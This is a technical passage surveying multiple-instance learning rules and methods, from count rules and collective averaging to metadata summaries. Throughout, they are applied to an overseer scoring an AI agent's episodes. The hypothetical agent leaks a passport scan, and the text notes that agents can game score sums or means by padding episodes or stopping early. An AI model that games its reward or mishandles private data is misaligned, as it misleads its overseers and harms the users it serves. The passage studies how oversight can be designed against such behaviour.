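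Irrelevant attributes hurt exact counts most. With only five relevant bits, there are 32 possible instances, and an unpruned tree keeps splitting until practically all of them have their own nodes. Adding ten irrelevant bits raises the number of possible instances to 32,768, while the training bags contain only about 3,000. If the tree splits on an irrelevant bit near its root, the instances of a concept scatter over two branches, and no node holds the full count. The tree avoids such splits only if the relevant bits are clearly associated with the labels. They are in the presence-based data, where a positive bag has on average 5.5 instances of each concept and a negative bag 1.8. In the exact-count data, the averages for the concept with four required instances are closer, at 4.0 in positive bags and 4.7 in negative bags.

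On the musk data, TLC classified 88.7% of molecules correctly in Musk 1 and 83.1% in Musk 2, both within one percentage point of Diverse Density. Here too, a method lost little by not assuming the any-positive rule. These scores may slightly overstate TLC's accuracy, because the researchers adopted their method of preparing the attributes after seeing that it improved the results.

### Models with a count term

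TLC learns concepts before it uses counts, so it fails when an association is weak. Later methods learn to classify and count instances jointly. *Multi-Instance Classification by Max-Margin Training of Cardinality-Based Markov Networks* (Hajimirsadeghi and Mori, 2015) uses a model that scores every combination of a bag label and hidden instance labels. Each instance with a positive label contributes its own score, and a separate count term depends only on the bag label and the number of positive instance labels. The model predicts the bag label from the highest-scoring combination.

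The designer specifies the rule in the count term. For the any-positive rule, the term forbids positive bags with no positive instances and negative bags with any. For a ratio rule, it forbids positive bags whose share of positive instances is below a set level and negative bags whose share is at or above that level. The researchers also let the model learn the term from data. This version divides the share of positive instances, from 0% to 100%, into equal segments and learns a weight for each. Its only fixed requirements are that a positive bag has at least one positive instance and a negative bag has at least one negative instance.

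A bag of m instances has 2ᵐ combinations of hidden labels, but the model doesn't have to try them all. For any number k of positive instances, the best choice is the k with the highest scores, so the model can sort the instances and compare m + 1 totals. For example, suppose four instances have scores 0.4, −0.3, −0.5 and −0.8, and the count term rules out some combinations without changing the totals of the rest. The best totals for zero to four positive instances are 0, 0.4, 0.1, −0.4 and −1.2. Under the any-positive rule, a positive bag can reach 0.4 and a negative bag only 0, so the prediction is positive. Under the rule "at least half", a positive bag needs two positive instances and can reach only 0.1, while a negative bag may have one and can reach 0.4, so the prediction is negative. If the 0.4 score is a false alarm, it decides the label under the any-positive rule but doesn't affect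 it under "at least half".

Hajimirsadeghi and Mori saw this effect when they tried to tell from traffic video whether a cyclist was wearing a helmet. Each bag was a cyclist's track through the video, and its instances were small image patches around the head, one per frame. They had 24 tracks, half of them with helmets, and tested each after training on the other 23. The any-positive version classified 14 tracks correctly, the "at least half" version 22, and the version that learned its count term 21. An ordinary SVM that classified single frames and took a majority vote got 19. The any-positive rule is literally true here, since one frame showing a helmet proves that the cyclist is wearing one. But the patches were poor and often off-centre, so the instance classifier wrongly detected helmets on many bareheaded cyclists. A count rule can therefore be the better choice when instance classifications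 are noisy, even if one correctly identified positive instance would be enough to label the bag. With only 24 tracks, a difference of one or two between methods is not meaningful.

On other tasks, the best rule depended on the label. In nursing-home footage labeled by whether anyone was falling, the any-positive version averaged 66.2% accuracy across the two classes, and "at least half" averaged 60.6%. In scenes labeled by what most people were doing, such as queuing or crossing a road, "at least half" reached 82.2% accuracy and the any-positive version 76.2%. The learned count term did worst on these scenes, at 72.3%, which the researchers attribute to overfitting because a model with many classes has many weights to learn. A designer who doesn't know the rule can learn it from data, but this takes more data than choosing the right rule in advance.

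*Learning from Majority Label* (Shiku, Matsuo and colleagues, 2025) studies bags labeled with the most common class among their instances. A network that sums its confidence in each class can predict a bag's label correctly while misclassifying the instances. Suppose its confidences in three classes are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for one instance and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for another. The sums are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, so the second class wins, although the network ranks it first for neither instance. If the bag's label is the second class, the bag prediction is already right, so training does little to correct the instance predictions. Shiku and colleagues push each confidence close to 0 or 1 before summing, so that the sum approximates a count. Their network classified single instances more accurately when the majority class made up at least 60% of a bag than when it made up less than 40%.

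Many networks output a probability for each instance instead of a score. For these networks, *A Unified Approach to Count-Based Weakly-Supervised Learning* (Shukla, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) computes the exact probability that k of n instances are positive. The method goes through the instances one at a time and updates the probability of each count. For three instances with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, treated as independent, the probability of no positives is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%, and the probabilities of one, two and three are 39.8%, 9.2% and 0.6%. "At least two" therefore has a probability of 9.8%, and the network can be trained to raise or lower it according to the bag's label. The probabilities for any range of counts can be summed in the same way, so the method covers both threshold rules and rules with a minimum and maximum count. However, the paper's multiple-instance experiments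 test only "at least one".

These calculations need the limits in advance. The theoretical paper *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011) likewise assumes that the learner is given the function that turns instance labels into the bag label. Pham, Raich and colleagues, in *Discriminative Probabilistic Framework for Generalized Multi-Instance Learning*, drop this assumption and learn the instance classifier together with the function that maps the number of positive instances to the bag label. They tested the method on bird-song recordings and images, using bag labels they generated from a threshold. When the threshold was high, the method predicted bag labels well and instance labels badly. Most bags were then negative, so a model could label nearly all bags correctly even if it classified instances poorly.

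### Tolerance for a few slips

Methods that learn about an AI's steps from its results often start with the strictest rule, any-positive, under which one bad step fails the whole episode. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which trains a model to judge the steps of a solution from the outcome alone, uses this rule. The rule suits calculations, where one wrong step usually ruins the answer. But agents often work on tasks that tolerate some mistakes, and an overseer may fail an episode only at the third mistake.

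The difference in what the verdicts reveal can be calculated by assuming that each step is faulty with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Failure is the positive label. An episode of ten steps has no faults with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 34.9%, exactly one with probability 38.7% and exactly two with probability 19.4%. The any-positive rule therefore fails 65.1% of episodes, and the three-strikes rule fails 7.0%. If an episode fails under three strikes, the chance that a given step is faulty is 0.1 × 22.5% ÷ 7.0% = 32.1%, where 22.5% is the chance that at least two of the other nine steps are faulty. The table gives the same figures for the other cases.

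| Steps | An episode fails with | Share of episodes that fail | Chance that a given step is faulty, after a fail | Chance that a given step is faulty, after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | one fault or more | 65.1% | 15.4% | 0% |
| 10 | three faults or more | 7.0% | 32.1% | 8.3% |
| 30 | one fault or more | 95.8% | 10.4% | 0% |
| 30 | three faults or more | 58.9% | 13.6% | 4.8% |

Suppose each step has a 10% chance of being faulty before any verdict. A pass lowers that chance to zero under the any-positive rule, but only to 8.3% under a three-strikes rule, which fails a ten-step episode if at least three steps are faulty. Because 93% of episodes pass under three strikes, passed episodes contain 77% of all faulty steps. A fail is rarer than under the any-positive rule and gives the learner more information about each step. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of hidden labels for ten steps,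 56 are consistent with a pass under three strikes and 968 with a fail. A model that predicts a pass for every ten-step episode is also right 93% of the time, so accuracy on the verdicts is a poor measure of how well a model judges steps, as Pham and colleagues found.

The three-strikes rule becomes much stricter as episodes get longer. An agent with the same fault rate per step fails 7.0% of ten-step episodes and 58.9% of thirty-step ones. If an episode instead fails when 30% of its steps are faulty, a thirty-step episode needs nine faults to fail, and only 0.2% do. Failing thirty-step episodes at six faults gives a failure rate of 7.3%, close to the ten-step rate. A designer who wants to judge long and short episodes by the same standard of work therefore can't use a fixed number or a fixed share of faults.

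These figures depend on faults being independent, but agents' faults often cluster because one misreading can spoil several later steps. In the extreme case, every step is faulty in a tenth of episodes and no step is faulty in the rest. Both rules then fail exactly 10% of episodes, and each episode's verdict determines the labels of all its steps.

### The trip with three strikes

The trip has two faulty steps, so it passes under a three-strike rule. It would fail if the incomplete final report counted as a third fault, a question that made no difference under the any-positive rule. The result also depends on how the software logs the episode. If typing the wrong address and sending the email are separate steps, the leak alone may count as two faults, and the trip would then fail even though the agent did nothing different.

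The rule also treats the leak like any other slip. An overseer would more plausibly fail an episode for either three minor slips or one serious fault. With failure as the positive label, no threshold rule can express this policy, because a threshold rule requires all its minimums to be met together. It would fail only episodes with at least three minor slips and a serious fault. With success as the positive label, the same policy is a count-based rule that allows at most two minor slips and no serious faults, and the trip fails because of the leak. Under the any-positive rule, the designer had to choose the positive label to match the overseer's reasoning. Here, that choice also determines whether a family of rules can express the policy.

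A rule can set both a minimum and a maximum count. Suppose the overseer wants the agent to ask the traveller at least one question, so that it doesn't guess, and at most three, so that it doesn't pester. The trip fails if the agent asks no questions or asks four. In the second case, a learner that looks for a bad step will find four reasonable questions. The fourth caused the failure by exceeding the limit, but it would have been welcome if the agent had asked it first.

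An overseer who already counts faults could report the number as well as the verdict. In *Training image classifiers using Semi-Weak Label Data*, Zhang, Shah and Raj (2021) train classifiers on bags labeled with exact counts, such as two dogs and one truck. On artificial bags of small photographs, they report better classification of single images than with labels that give only presence or only proportions, and results comparable to training with a label for every image. They argue that counts take little more effort to collect, because people can count a few objects at a glance. Faults in an agent's record take longer to find, but a count narrows down where they are. For ten steps, a report of exactly two faults leaves 45 of the 1,024 possible combinations of sound and faulty steps, whereas a bare fail under the any-positive rule leaves 1,023.

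## Collective rules: every instance contributes

An overseer judging the quality of a whole episode has to consider the sound steps as well as the faults. Xu (2003), in *Statistical Learning in Multiple Instance Problems*, proposed a rule for such judgements, in which the bag label is a collective property of all the instances. One of Xu's examples is a warehouse that stores fruit in batches, one per orchard, some of which turn out months later to be diseased. The disease may start in one or two fruits, but if most of the fruit resists it, the symptoms stay negligible and the batch counts as healthy, so the any-positive rule doesn't fit.

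Researchers use the word "collective" in several senses. Carbonneau and colleagues apply it to every rule in which more than one instance defines the label, which includes the beach and traffic-jam rules. Foulds and Frank point out that Xu never defined the collective assumption precisely. They reserve the name for the model that all of Xu's algorithms share, in which a bag's probability of being positive is the mean of its instances' probabilities.

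### A bag as a sample

The model treats a bag as a sample from a population that belongs to that bag alone. A molecule, for example, can take far more shapes than a chemist measures, and the measured ones are a sample of them. Write Pr(x | b) for the probability of drawing instance x from the population of bag b, and p(x) for the probability that x is positive. Suppose that nature labels a bag by drawing one instance from its population and labelling that instance. Averaging over all the instances it could draw gives

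Pr(+ | b) = ∫ p(x) Pr(x | b) dx.

Nobody knows Pr(x | b), but the n observed instances are draws from it, so their average estimates the integral:

Pr(+ | b) ≈ (p(x₁) + … + p(xₙ)) / n.

A designer who wants a definite verdict can call the bag positive when this mean is at least 0.5.

Under the collective rule, each extra instance, here a new conformation, only makes the estimate of the mean more precise, whereas under the any-positive rule it is another chance to find a witness.

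Xu used this view to argue that averaging suits drug data even if a single shape does the binding. The sampled shapes are unlikely to include exactly that one, and measurement errors blur the shapes that are included. A model that relies on one sampled shape therefore relies on one that is slightly wrong, whereas a mean uses all the nearby shapes. This may be why averaging did about as well as the any-positive methods on the musk data, although Xu argued for this explanation without testing it.

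### MIWrapper

Frank and Xu's MIWrapper (2003) applies the collective rule with any ordinary classifier that outputs probabilities. Like TLC, it gives each training instance its bag's label and weights the instances so that every bag has the same total weight. It then trains the classifier on the pooled instances. For a new bag, it averages the classifier's probabilities over the bag's instances.

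Copying the labels mislabels many instances, and Xu concedes that it biases the probabilities, though the resulting classifications are often good. Foulds (2008), in *Learning Instance Weights in Multi-Instance Learning*, compared MIWrapper with more elaborate methods on 15 data sets. One such method, MILES, describes each bag by how close its nearest instance is to each training instance and trains a classifier on these similarities. MILES had the best single result on Musk 2, at 90.4% against 82.8% for MIWrapper. But MIWrapper almost always did as well when used with suitable classifiers, and it reached 82.6% against 77.5% on photographs labelled by whether they showed people.

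The collective rule also treats the two labels symmetrically, so a designer does not have to choose which one is positive. If the mean probability of a positive label is 0.7, the mean probability of a negative one is 0.3, and swapping the labels changes nothing. One of Foulds's small data sets came in two versions that differed only in which label counted as positive. EM-DD, which assumes the any-positive rule, scored 68.5% on one version and 31.5% on the other. MIWrapper, which uses the collective rule, scored 69.0% on both with boosted decision stumps.

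### Unequal weights

A plain mean gives every instance the same influence, including irrelevant ones. Foulds imagines a photo library in which 85% of the pictures show tigers and every picture shows some animal's eyes. A segment with eyes then has an 85% chance of coming from a tiger picture, but eyes don't help distinguish tiger pictures from the others. The plain mean still counts such a segment as strong evidence for a tiger.

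The weighted collective rule adds a positive weight w(x) for each instance:

Pr(+ | b) = (w(x₁)p(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)p(xₙ)) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)).

The probability p(x) gives the direction of the evidence, and the weight w(x) gives its importance. In Foulds's example of a student applying for scholarships, p(x) is how warmly a referee recommends her, and w(x) is how much the committee cares about that referee's opinion. A lukewarm letter from a famous professor has a lower p(x) but a higher w(x) than a glowing letter from an unknown lecturer.

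Large weights on positive instances bring the rule close to the any-positive rule. Let every positive instance have p = 1 and weight W, and every negative instance p = 0 and weight 1. A bag of n instances with a single positive one has the mean

W / (W + n − 1),

which reaches 0.5 when W is at least n − 1. A weight of 9 is enough for bags of ten, and a weight of 99 for bags of a hundred. A bag with no positive instance has a mean of 0, so it stays negative whatever the weights. The match is exact up to a certain bag size, but no fixed weight works for bags of every size.

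### Signed weights and the bias

Foulds's other rule, the weighted linear threshold rule, adds up signed weights instead of averaging probabilities. Each instance has a class c(x), which is +1 or −1, and a positive weight w(x). A fixed number b, the bias, completes the sum:

Y(X) = 1 ⇔ w(x₁)c(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)c(xₙ) + b ≥ 0.

Any weighted collective verdict can take this form. The weighted mean is at least 0.5 exactly when

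w(x₁)(p(x₁) − 0.5) + … + w(xₙ)(p(xₙ) − 0.5) ≥ 0,

because multiplying both sides by the total weight, which is positive, doesn't change the comparison. Each instance's new weight is the size of w(x)(p(x) − 0.5), its class is the sign, and b is 0. The conversion also works in reverse if b is 0. Instances of class +1 get p = 1, those of class −1 get p = 0, and the weights stay the same.

With any other bias the conversion can fail. Foulds gives an example with two kinds of instance, t and f, in which a bag is positive if

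2 × (number of t) − (number of f) − 3 ≥ 0.

The bag {t} scores −1 and is negative, while {t, t} scores 1 and is positive. A weighted mean has the same value, p(t), for both bags, so no weights or cut-off can separate them. Foulds and Frank say that the two rules become equivalent if the weighted mean gets an adjustable cut-off in place of 0.5, but this is true only when all bags have the same total weight. A cut-off θ turns the condition into a sum of the terms w(x)(p(x) − θ), which again has no bias term, so the cut-off adds no new rules.

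A weighted mean depends on what share of the evidence is positive, while a negative bias requires a fixed amount of positive evidence. With a weight of 1 for faults, 0.001 for sound steps and a bias of −2.5, the weighted linear threshold rule reproduces the three-strikes rule for every episode of up to 500 steps. Neither the weighted mean nor the weighted linear threshold rule can express a presence-based rule with two required concepts, as in the example of the door with two different locks, because both give each instance a fixed contribution.

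### Learning the weights

Learning a weighted collective rule requires estimating both p(x) and w(x) from bag labels. Foulds proposed IFLIW (Iterative Framework for Learning Instance Weights), which starts from MIWrapper.

1. Train MIWrapper's classifier with equal weights for all instances.
2. Compare the uncertainty (entropy) of the classifier's prediction for each instance with the uncertainty of the overall class frequencies. Multiply the instance's weight by e raised to the difference.
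3. Retrain the classifier with the new weights, keeping every bag's total the same, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Fit a regression model to the final weights, so that new instances can get weights too.

If half the bags are positive, then apart from a rescaling of all the weights, an instance with a predicted probability of 0.5 keeps its weight, one with 0.9 has its weight multiplied by 1.44, and one with 1 has it doubled. In the tiger library, the segments with eyes have a probability equal to the overall frequency, 85%, so their weight doesn't grow. But a segment that lowers the probability of a tiger from 85% to 15% doesn't gain weight either, because a 15% chance is as uncertain as an 85% chance. IFLIW therefore undervalues some strong evidence when the classes are unbalanced.

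It also magnifies the classifier's mistakes. In one of Foulds's artificial data sets, a small region happened to contain instances with only one label. The classifier became confident there, the weights rose, and after five rounds they were about twenty times those of nearby instances, a ratio far from the true one.

Many combinations of p and w produce the same verdicts. Under the 0.5 cut-off, only the product w(x)(p(x) − 0.5) matters, and it is 0.4 both for an instance with weight 4 and probability 0.6 and for one with weight 1 and probability 0.9. We therefore can't tell from an overseer's verdicts alone whether she thought a step was serious but only possibly wrong, or minor but clearly wrong. The weighted linear threshold rule avoids most of this ambiguity by using a single number for each instance's influence.

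To learn that rule, Foulds changed one operation in MILES. MILES measures how close a bag comes to a training instance by the bag's nearest instance only. The new version, YARDS (Yet Another Radial Distance-based Similarity measure), adds up the closeness of all the bag's instances:

s(x, B) = exp(−‖B₁ − x‖² / σ²) + … + exp(−‖Bₙ − x‖² / σ²),

where x is the training instance, B₁, …, Bₙ are the instances in the bag and σ sets how quickly closeness falls with distance. A linear classifier trained on these sums is a weighted linear threshold rule. Its weight function is a sum of bell curves, one centred on each training instance, and rules whose weights don't have roughly that shape are out of reach.

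Foulds tested YARDS on bags of ten instances labelled by the rule with t and f. MILES did no better than chance, because it detects whether a t is present but can't count the t's. YARDS reached 100% with all nine classifiers, but only after Foulds reduced σ. At the original setting, three of the nine were at chance. MIWrapper also reached 100% with eight of the nine. No mean can express the rule in general, but in bags of exactly ten the rule reduces to "at least five t's", which a mean can express, so the test didn't show what the bias adds. MIWrapper's probabilities were still poor, with a root mean squared error of about 0.46, barely better than the 0.50 from always predicting 50%.

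Learned weights helped little on real data. Foulds compared each method's accuracy with MIWrapper's, using nine classifiers on the 15 data sets. IFLIW was significantly more accurate in 4 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 10, while YARDS was significantly more accurate in 10 and significantly less accurate in 44. Foulds suggests that YARDS did poorly partly because σ was not tuned. IFLIW had often improved the probability estimates on artificial data, where its assumption held, but this gain did not carry over to the real data. Weights set from domain knowledge may therefore work better than weights learned from a few hundred bag labels.

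### Scores in place of verdicts

Some overseers give a score instead of a pass or a fail. Learning from such labels is called multiple-instance regression. Carbonneau and colleagues describe two approaches, one that takes the bag's value from a single instance and one that uses an average or weighted combination of all its instances. Ray and Page's multiple-instance regression (2001) takes the single-instance approach. It assumes that each bag has one primary instance, whose features determine the score. Since the primary instances are unknown, the learner alternates between picking the instance in each bag that best fits the current regression model and refitting the model to the chosen instances.

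Suppose an overseer gives the trip 0 out of 10 solely because of the leaked passport scan, which makes the leak the primary instance. A learner that assumes averaging will assign 0 to all ten steps, including the fare comparison. Now suppose she averages instead, giving 10 to each sound step, 5 to the wrong date and 0 to the leak, for a score of 8.5. A learner that assumes a primary instance will look for one step worth 8.5. It will probably pick a sound step and learn nothing about the leak.

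The primary-instance assumption also becomes easier to satisfy as bags grow. In an episode of a hundred steps, some step will fit almost any score, so a good fit is weak evidence for the assumption. A new episode has no score for picking out the primary step, so the learner needs another rule to make a prediction.

Summing step scores instead of averaging them gives different results when episodes vary in length. If every step scores 0.8, the mean is 0.8 regardless of length, but the sum is 8 for ten steps and 80 for a hundred. Reinforcement learning usually uses sums, and methods that divide an episode's return among its steps are designed to find step rewards that add up to it. An agent trained on a sum of positive scores gains from every extra step, useful or not, while one trained on a sum of penalties gains from stopping early. Under a mean, an extra step helps only if it scores above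 the average so far, so an agent with a mediocre average can raise it by adding easy steps.

### Average quality and stakes

Read as a verdict rule, the plain collective rule judges an episode by its average quality. With failure as the positive label and each step either faulty (p = 1) or sound (p = 0), the mean is the fault rate. The trip has two faulty steps in ten, a rate of 0.2, and passes at a cut-off of 0.5. The weighted rule lets the overseer average by stakes. If sending the passport scan has weight 20 and every other step weight 1, the weighted rate is

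(20 + 1) / (20 + 9) = 21/29 ≈ 0.72,

and the trip fails.

The table adds two variants of the trip and a weighted linear threshold rule. Under that rule, a leak has weight 20, any other fault has weight 1, a sound step has weight 0.01, and the bias is −10.

| Episode | Plain mean | Mean weighted by stakes | Signed weights with a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip as it happened | 0.20, pass | 0.72, fail | 10.92, fail |
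| Scan sent correctly | 0.10, pass | 0.03, pass | −9.09, pass |
| Trip with 14 more sound steps | 0.08, pass | 0.49, pass | 10.78, fail |

In the last row, fourteen harmless steps, such as checking the weather, dilute the weighted rate to just below the cut-off, even though the passport scan still went to a stranger. The bias prevents this because it requires a fixed amount of fault rather than a proportion.

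Weighting by stakes has another side effect when the weight is attached to the kind of step rather than to the fault. If the agent sends the scan correctly, that step adds a weight of 20 to the sound side, so the agent could get all nine other steps wrong and still pass, with a weighted fault rate of 9/29, or 0.31. Giving the large weight only to a leak, as in the approximation of the any-positive rule, prevents this, but the learner or overseer must be able to tell a leak from an ordinary email.

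Dilution is worst under the plain mean. In a 100-step episode, one serious fault raises the fault rate by at most 0.01. Lowering the cut-off to 0.01 would catch it, but a ten-step episode would then fail for a single trivial fault.

Shanmugam, Blalock and Guttag (2018), in *Multiple Instance Learning for ECG Risk Stratification*, used heart recordings to predict which patients would die of cardiovascular disease after a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Each bag was one patient's recording and contained up to 1,000 instances, which were short runs of consecutive heartbeats. The researchers assumed that high-risk patients have a larger share of abnormal runs, but that most of their heartbeats still look normal. So they averaged only the highest 20% of the instance predictions. For death within 90 days, this gave an AUC of 0.81, and averaging the top 10% or 50% instead made no significant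 difference. A version that learned how to combine the predictions reached only 0.64, probably because just 107 of the 4,975 patients had died within 90 days.

Averaging the top fifth reduces dilution but doesn't remove it. One grave step in 100 now moves the score by up to 0.05, which is still small against a cut-off of 0.5. The heart study didn't need such a cut-off because it ranked patients and called the top quarter high risk. An overseer could rank episodes the same way to choose which to review.

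Xu also offers averaging log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), as an alternative to averaging probabilities. Log-odds have no upper limit, so one very confident prediction can outweigh many mild ones. Take nine steps with a fault probability of 0.3 and one with 0.999. The mean probability is 0.37, while averaging log-odds and converting back gives 0.48. If the tenth probability rises to 0.9999, the mean stays at 0.37, but the log-odds version rises to 0.54 and the episode fails. The verdict depends on whether the classifier is 99.9% or 99.99% sure, a distinction few classifiers make reliably.

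## Metadata rules: the label depends on a summary of the bag

Every rule so far starts from a value for each instance, such as a hidden label, a concept or a probability. But an overseer can reach a verdict without judging any single step. She may look at how long the episode took, what it cost and what the closing report says, and decide from those. Xu called learning methods of this kind metadata approaches, and Foulds and Frank call the matching rule a metadata assumption. The bag label depends on features of the whole bag:

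Y(X) = f(m(X)),

where m turns the bag X into a fixed list of numbers, its summary, and f is any function from such lists to labels. No instance needs a label of its own.

Stated this generally, the assumption excludes almost nothing. If instances come in four kinds and the summary records which kinds a bag contains, f can be any of 65,536 rules, of which only 16 are any-positive. The assumption restricts the labels only once the designer chooses m, because two bags with the same summary must then get the same label. TLC's row of node counts is also such a summary.

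### Simple MI

The simplest method, Simple MI, replaces each bag with one feature vector and trains an ordinary classifier on these vectors. The vector contains either the arithmetic or geometric mean of each feature over the bag, or each feature's minimum and maximum. This reduces the Musk 2 dataset from 6,598 rows to 102.

Suppose each payment an agent makes is described by its amount in euros and a second feature that is 1 if the traveller's approval is missing and 0 otherwise. In one episode the agent pays €500 with approval and €10 without, which gives the instances (500, 0) and (10, 1). In another it pays €500 without approval and €10 with it, which gives (500, 1) and (10, 0). Both episodes have arithmetic mean (255, 0.5), minimum (10, 0) and maximum (500, 1). An overseer who objects to large unapproved payments would fail only the second episode, but Simple MI has to give both the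 same label, because it summarises each feature separately and does not record which values occurred together. Cheplygina, Tax and Loog (2013) make the general point that reducing a complex object to a single feature vector may lose important differences between objects.

The mean dilutes a lone witness as the bag grows, as under the collective rule, but the maximum keeps its full value.

Dong (2006), in *A Comparison of Multi-instance Learning Algorithms*, tested 16 algorithms on 15 data sets. Simple MI came first on three of them. One involved predicting which molecules cause mutations (82.2%). The other two were versions of a puzzle about toy trains, in which each train is a bag of cars and the label is its direction, east or west (93.5% on both). The two versions swap which direction counts as positive, the change that made EM-DD's results differ so much.

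Those train results need some caution because the puzzle has only 20 labelled trains, as Gärtner, Lloyd and Flach mention. Also, only a decision tree and a rule learner reached 93.5%, both trained on arithmetic means. The tree scored 56.0% on geometric means and 54.0% on minimums and maximums, and logistic regression on arithmetic means scored 53.0%. Dong ranked Simple MI by the best test accuracy among eleven ordinary classifiers, while most special-purpose methods had only a few versions, so Simple MI had more chances to come first by luck.

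Dong's ranking puts MIWrapper first on Musk 1 with 90.7%, but it leaves out one of Simple MI's best results, the 92.6% Dong reports for a support vector machine on minimums and maximums. The difference means little because Musk 1 has only 92 molecules. Simple MI did worse on three text data sets, where fewer than 3% of the test documents were positive. Its AUC, the chance that a random positive bag scores above a random negative one, was 0.78 to 0.80, against 0.84 to 0.88 for the best methods, though Dong tried it there with only one classifier. Across all 15 data sets, methods built on the any-positive rule showed a clear advantage only in identifying one family of proteins.

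### The MI kernel as a summary

The bag kernel of Gartner and colleagues doesn't seem to involve a summary, since it compares two bags instance by instance:

k(X, Y) = Σ k_I(x, y)ᵖ, summed over all pairs with x in X and y in Y,

where k_I is an ordinary kernel on instances and p is a power that the designer chooses. But every kernel is a dot product of transformed feature vectors. If φ is the transformation that belongs to k_Iᵖ, then k_I(x, y)ᵖ = φ(x) · φ(y), and because a dot product distributes over sums,

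k(X, Y) = Σ Σ φ(x) · φ(y) = (Σ φ(x)) · (Σ φ(y)).

The bag kernel is therefore a dot product between two summaries, each the sum of a bag's transformed instances. For example, suppose the instance kernel equals 1 for identical instances and 0 otherwise, and the bags are {A, A, B} and {A, B, B}. Of the nine instance pairs, two match on A and two on B, so the bag kernel equals 4. The summaries are the counts (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose dot product is also 4.

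A support vector machine with this kernel scores a bag by a linear function of the summary. The score can be split up again:

v · Σ φ(x) + b = Σ v · φ(x) + b.

Each instance adds a fixed amount, v · φ(x), to a bias b. This is Foulds's weighted linear threshold rule, with the size of v · φ(x) as the weight and its sign as the class. In *Marginalized Multi-Instance Kernels*, Kwok and Cheung object that the kernel implicitly treats all instances in a bag as equally important. That is true of the sum, which counts every instance once, but in the trained classifier one kind of instance can still contribute much more than another.

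This flexibility is why the kernel can separate any-positive bags, provided that the instances are separable and p is large enough. Suppose a linear score on the features of k_I gives every positive instance at least 1 and every negative instance between 0 and 0.8. The p-th power of that score is a linear score on φ. In a negative bag of ten instances, the powers add up to at most 10 × 0.8ᵖ. With p = 1 this limit is 8, which is too high because a positive bag may score as little as 1. With p = 11 it is 0.86, and a cut-off between 0.86 and 1 separates all the bags. Bags of a hundred need p = 21. No fixed p works for bags of every size, just as no fixed weight makes the weighted collective rule imitate the any-positive rule for every size.

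The result shows that a suitable classifier exists, but a learner may still fail to find it. When Gärtner, Lloyd and Flach chose one of the kernel's parameters by cross-validation within each training fold, their support vector machine classified 81.0% of Musk 1 and 85.5% of Musk 2 correctly. Iterated discrimination, which does assume the any-positive rule, scored about 11 points higher on Musk 1 and about four points higher on Musk 2.

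### Describing a bag by what it resembles

Other methods summarise a bag by its similarity to things the learner has stored. MILES stores every instance from the training bags. For each stored instance x, the summary of a bag B has one entry,

s(x, B) = max over j of exp(−‖Bⱼ − x‖² / σ²),

which is 1 if B contains x itself and falls towards 0 as the nearest instance in B gets further away. With a single feature, stored instances 2, 5 and 9, and σ² = 4, the bag {3, 9} becomes (0.78, 0.37, 1). A classifier then learns which entries matter. Its developers used a support vector machine that sets most weights to zero, so that only a few stored instances affect the label.

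Closeness to a stored instance counts as evidence for a positive label if that instance's weight is positive, and against it if the weight is negative. MILES can therefore learn that a beach needs something like sand and something like water. But it failed Foulds's test that required counting, because adding a second 9 to the bag doesn't change the summary. MILES also assumes that distance in feature space reflects the differences that matter for the label, and that the important kinds of instance already occur in the training bags.

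Foulds and Frank, in *Revisiting Multiple-Instance Learning via Embedded Instance Selection*, compared MILES with Simple MI on 15 data sets, using the same classifier (100 boosted decision stumps) for both. Simple MI summarized each bag by arithmetic means. The table shows six of the data sets.

| Data set | Accuracy, MILES | Accuracy, Simple MI | Training time, MILES | Training time, Simple MI |
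|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk 1 | 88.0% | 83.2% | 4.3 s | 3.0 s |
| Musk 2 | 83.2% | 78.7% | 284.7 s | 3.5 s |
| Mutation-causing molecules (chains) | 86.0% | 81.2% | 88.1 s | 0.2 s |
| Protein family | 89.3% | 86.2% | 624.2 s | 0.1 s |
| Photographs of elephants | 80.9% | 86.5% | 36.5 s | 3.7 s |
| Photographs of people | 75.6% | 79.0% | 385.1 s | 4.5 s |

The differences in accuracy were not significant on any of the 15 data sets, but MILES scored higher on all six sets of molecules and on the proteins, while Simple MI scored higher on all six sets of photographs. This pattern would make sense if a single shape often decides what a molecule does, while the whole background helps to identify a photograph. It could also be an artefact of the choice of σ, because Foulds and Frank used the same value on every data set, the one MILES's developers had chosen for Musk 2.

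BARTMIP stores whole bags instead of instances. It sorts the training bags into k clusters and describes each bag by its distance to the most central bag in each cluster. This requires a distance between bags, and BARTMIP was tested with three. The minimal Hausdorff distance is the distance between the two closest instances from different bags. The maximal version finds the distance from every instance in either bag to the nearest instance in the other, and takes the largest. The average version takes the mean of these distances. For the bags {1, 2} and {2, 9}, the distances to the nearest instance are 1 and 0 from the first bag and 0 and 7 from the second, so the minimal distance is 0, the maximal is 7 and the average is 2.

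Each choice of distance assumes something about what makes two bags alike. If every trip begins with the same request form, the minimal distance between any two trips is 0, whatever the agent did afterwards. Under the maximal distance, one unusual step makes a trip look far from all the others.

Citation-kNN, from Wang and Zucker, labels a bag by a vote among neighbouring bags instead of training a classifier. The voters are the training bags nearest to the new one (its references) and the training bags that would count the new one among their own nearest (its citers). With two references, four citers and the minimal distance, it was the strongest of the distance-based methods Dong tested on the musk data, at 90.4% on Musk 1 and 84.6% on Musk 2. Wang and Zucker had chosen those settings for the musk data, and according to the review by Foulds and Frank they did so using the test data, which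 makes their own comparisons optimistic. On photographs of elephants, foxes and tigers, the same settings gave exactly 50% in every run, the same result as labelling every photograph alike.

Voting by neighbours assumes that similar bags share a label, and that the training set is dense enough to contain similar bags. Møllersen, Hardeberg and Godtliebsen (2018), in *A bag-to-class divergence approach to multiple-instance learning*, warn that with few training bags, the distances from a new bag to the stored ones become somewhat arbitrary with respect to its true label. They imagine sorting images of sea and sky. Deep green occurs only in sea images, while white occurs in both, as waves or clouds. If no stored image contains both colours, a measure that treats each bag as a probability distribution can put a new green and white image infinitely far from all of them. They instead pool the instances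 of each class and compare the new bag with the two pools. The sea pool contains both colours, so the new image is a finite distance from it and is classified as sea.

### Verdicts by overall impression

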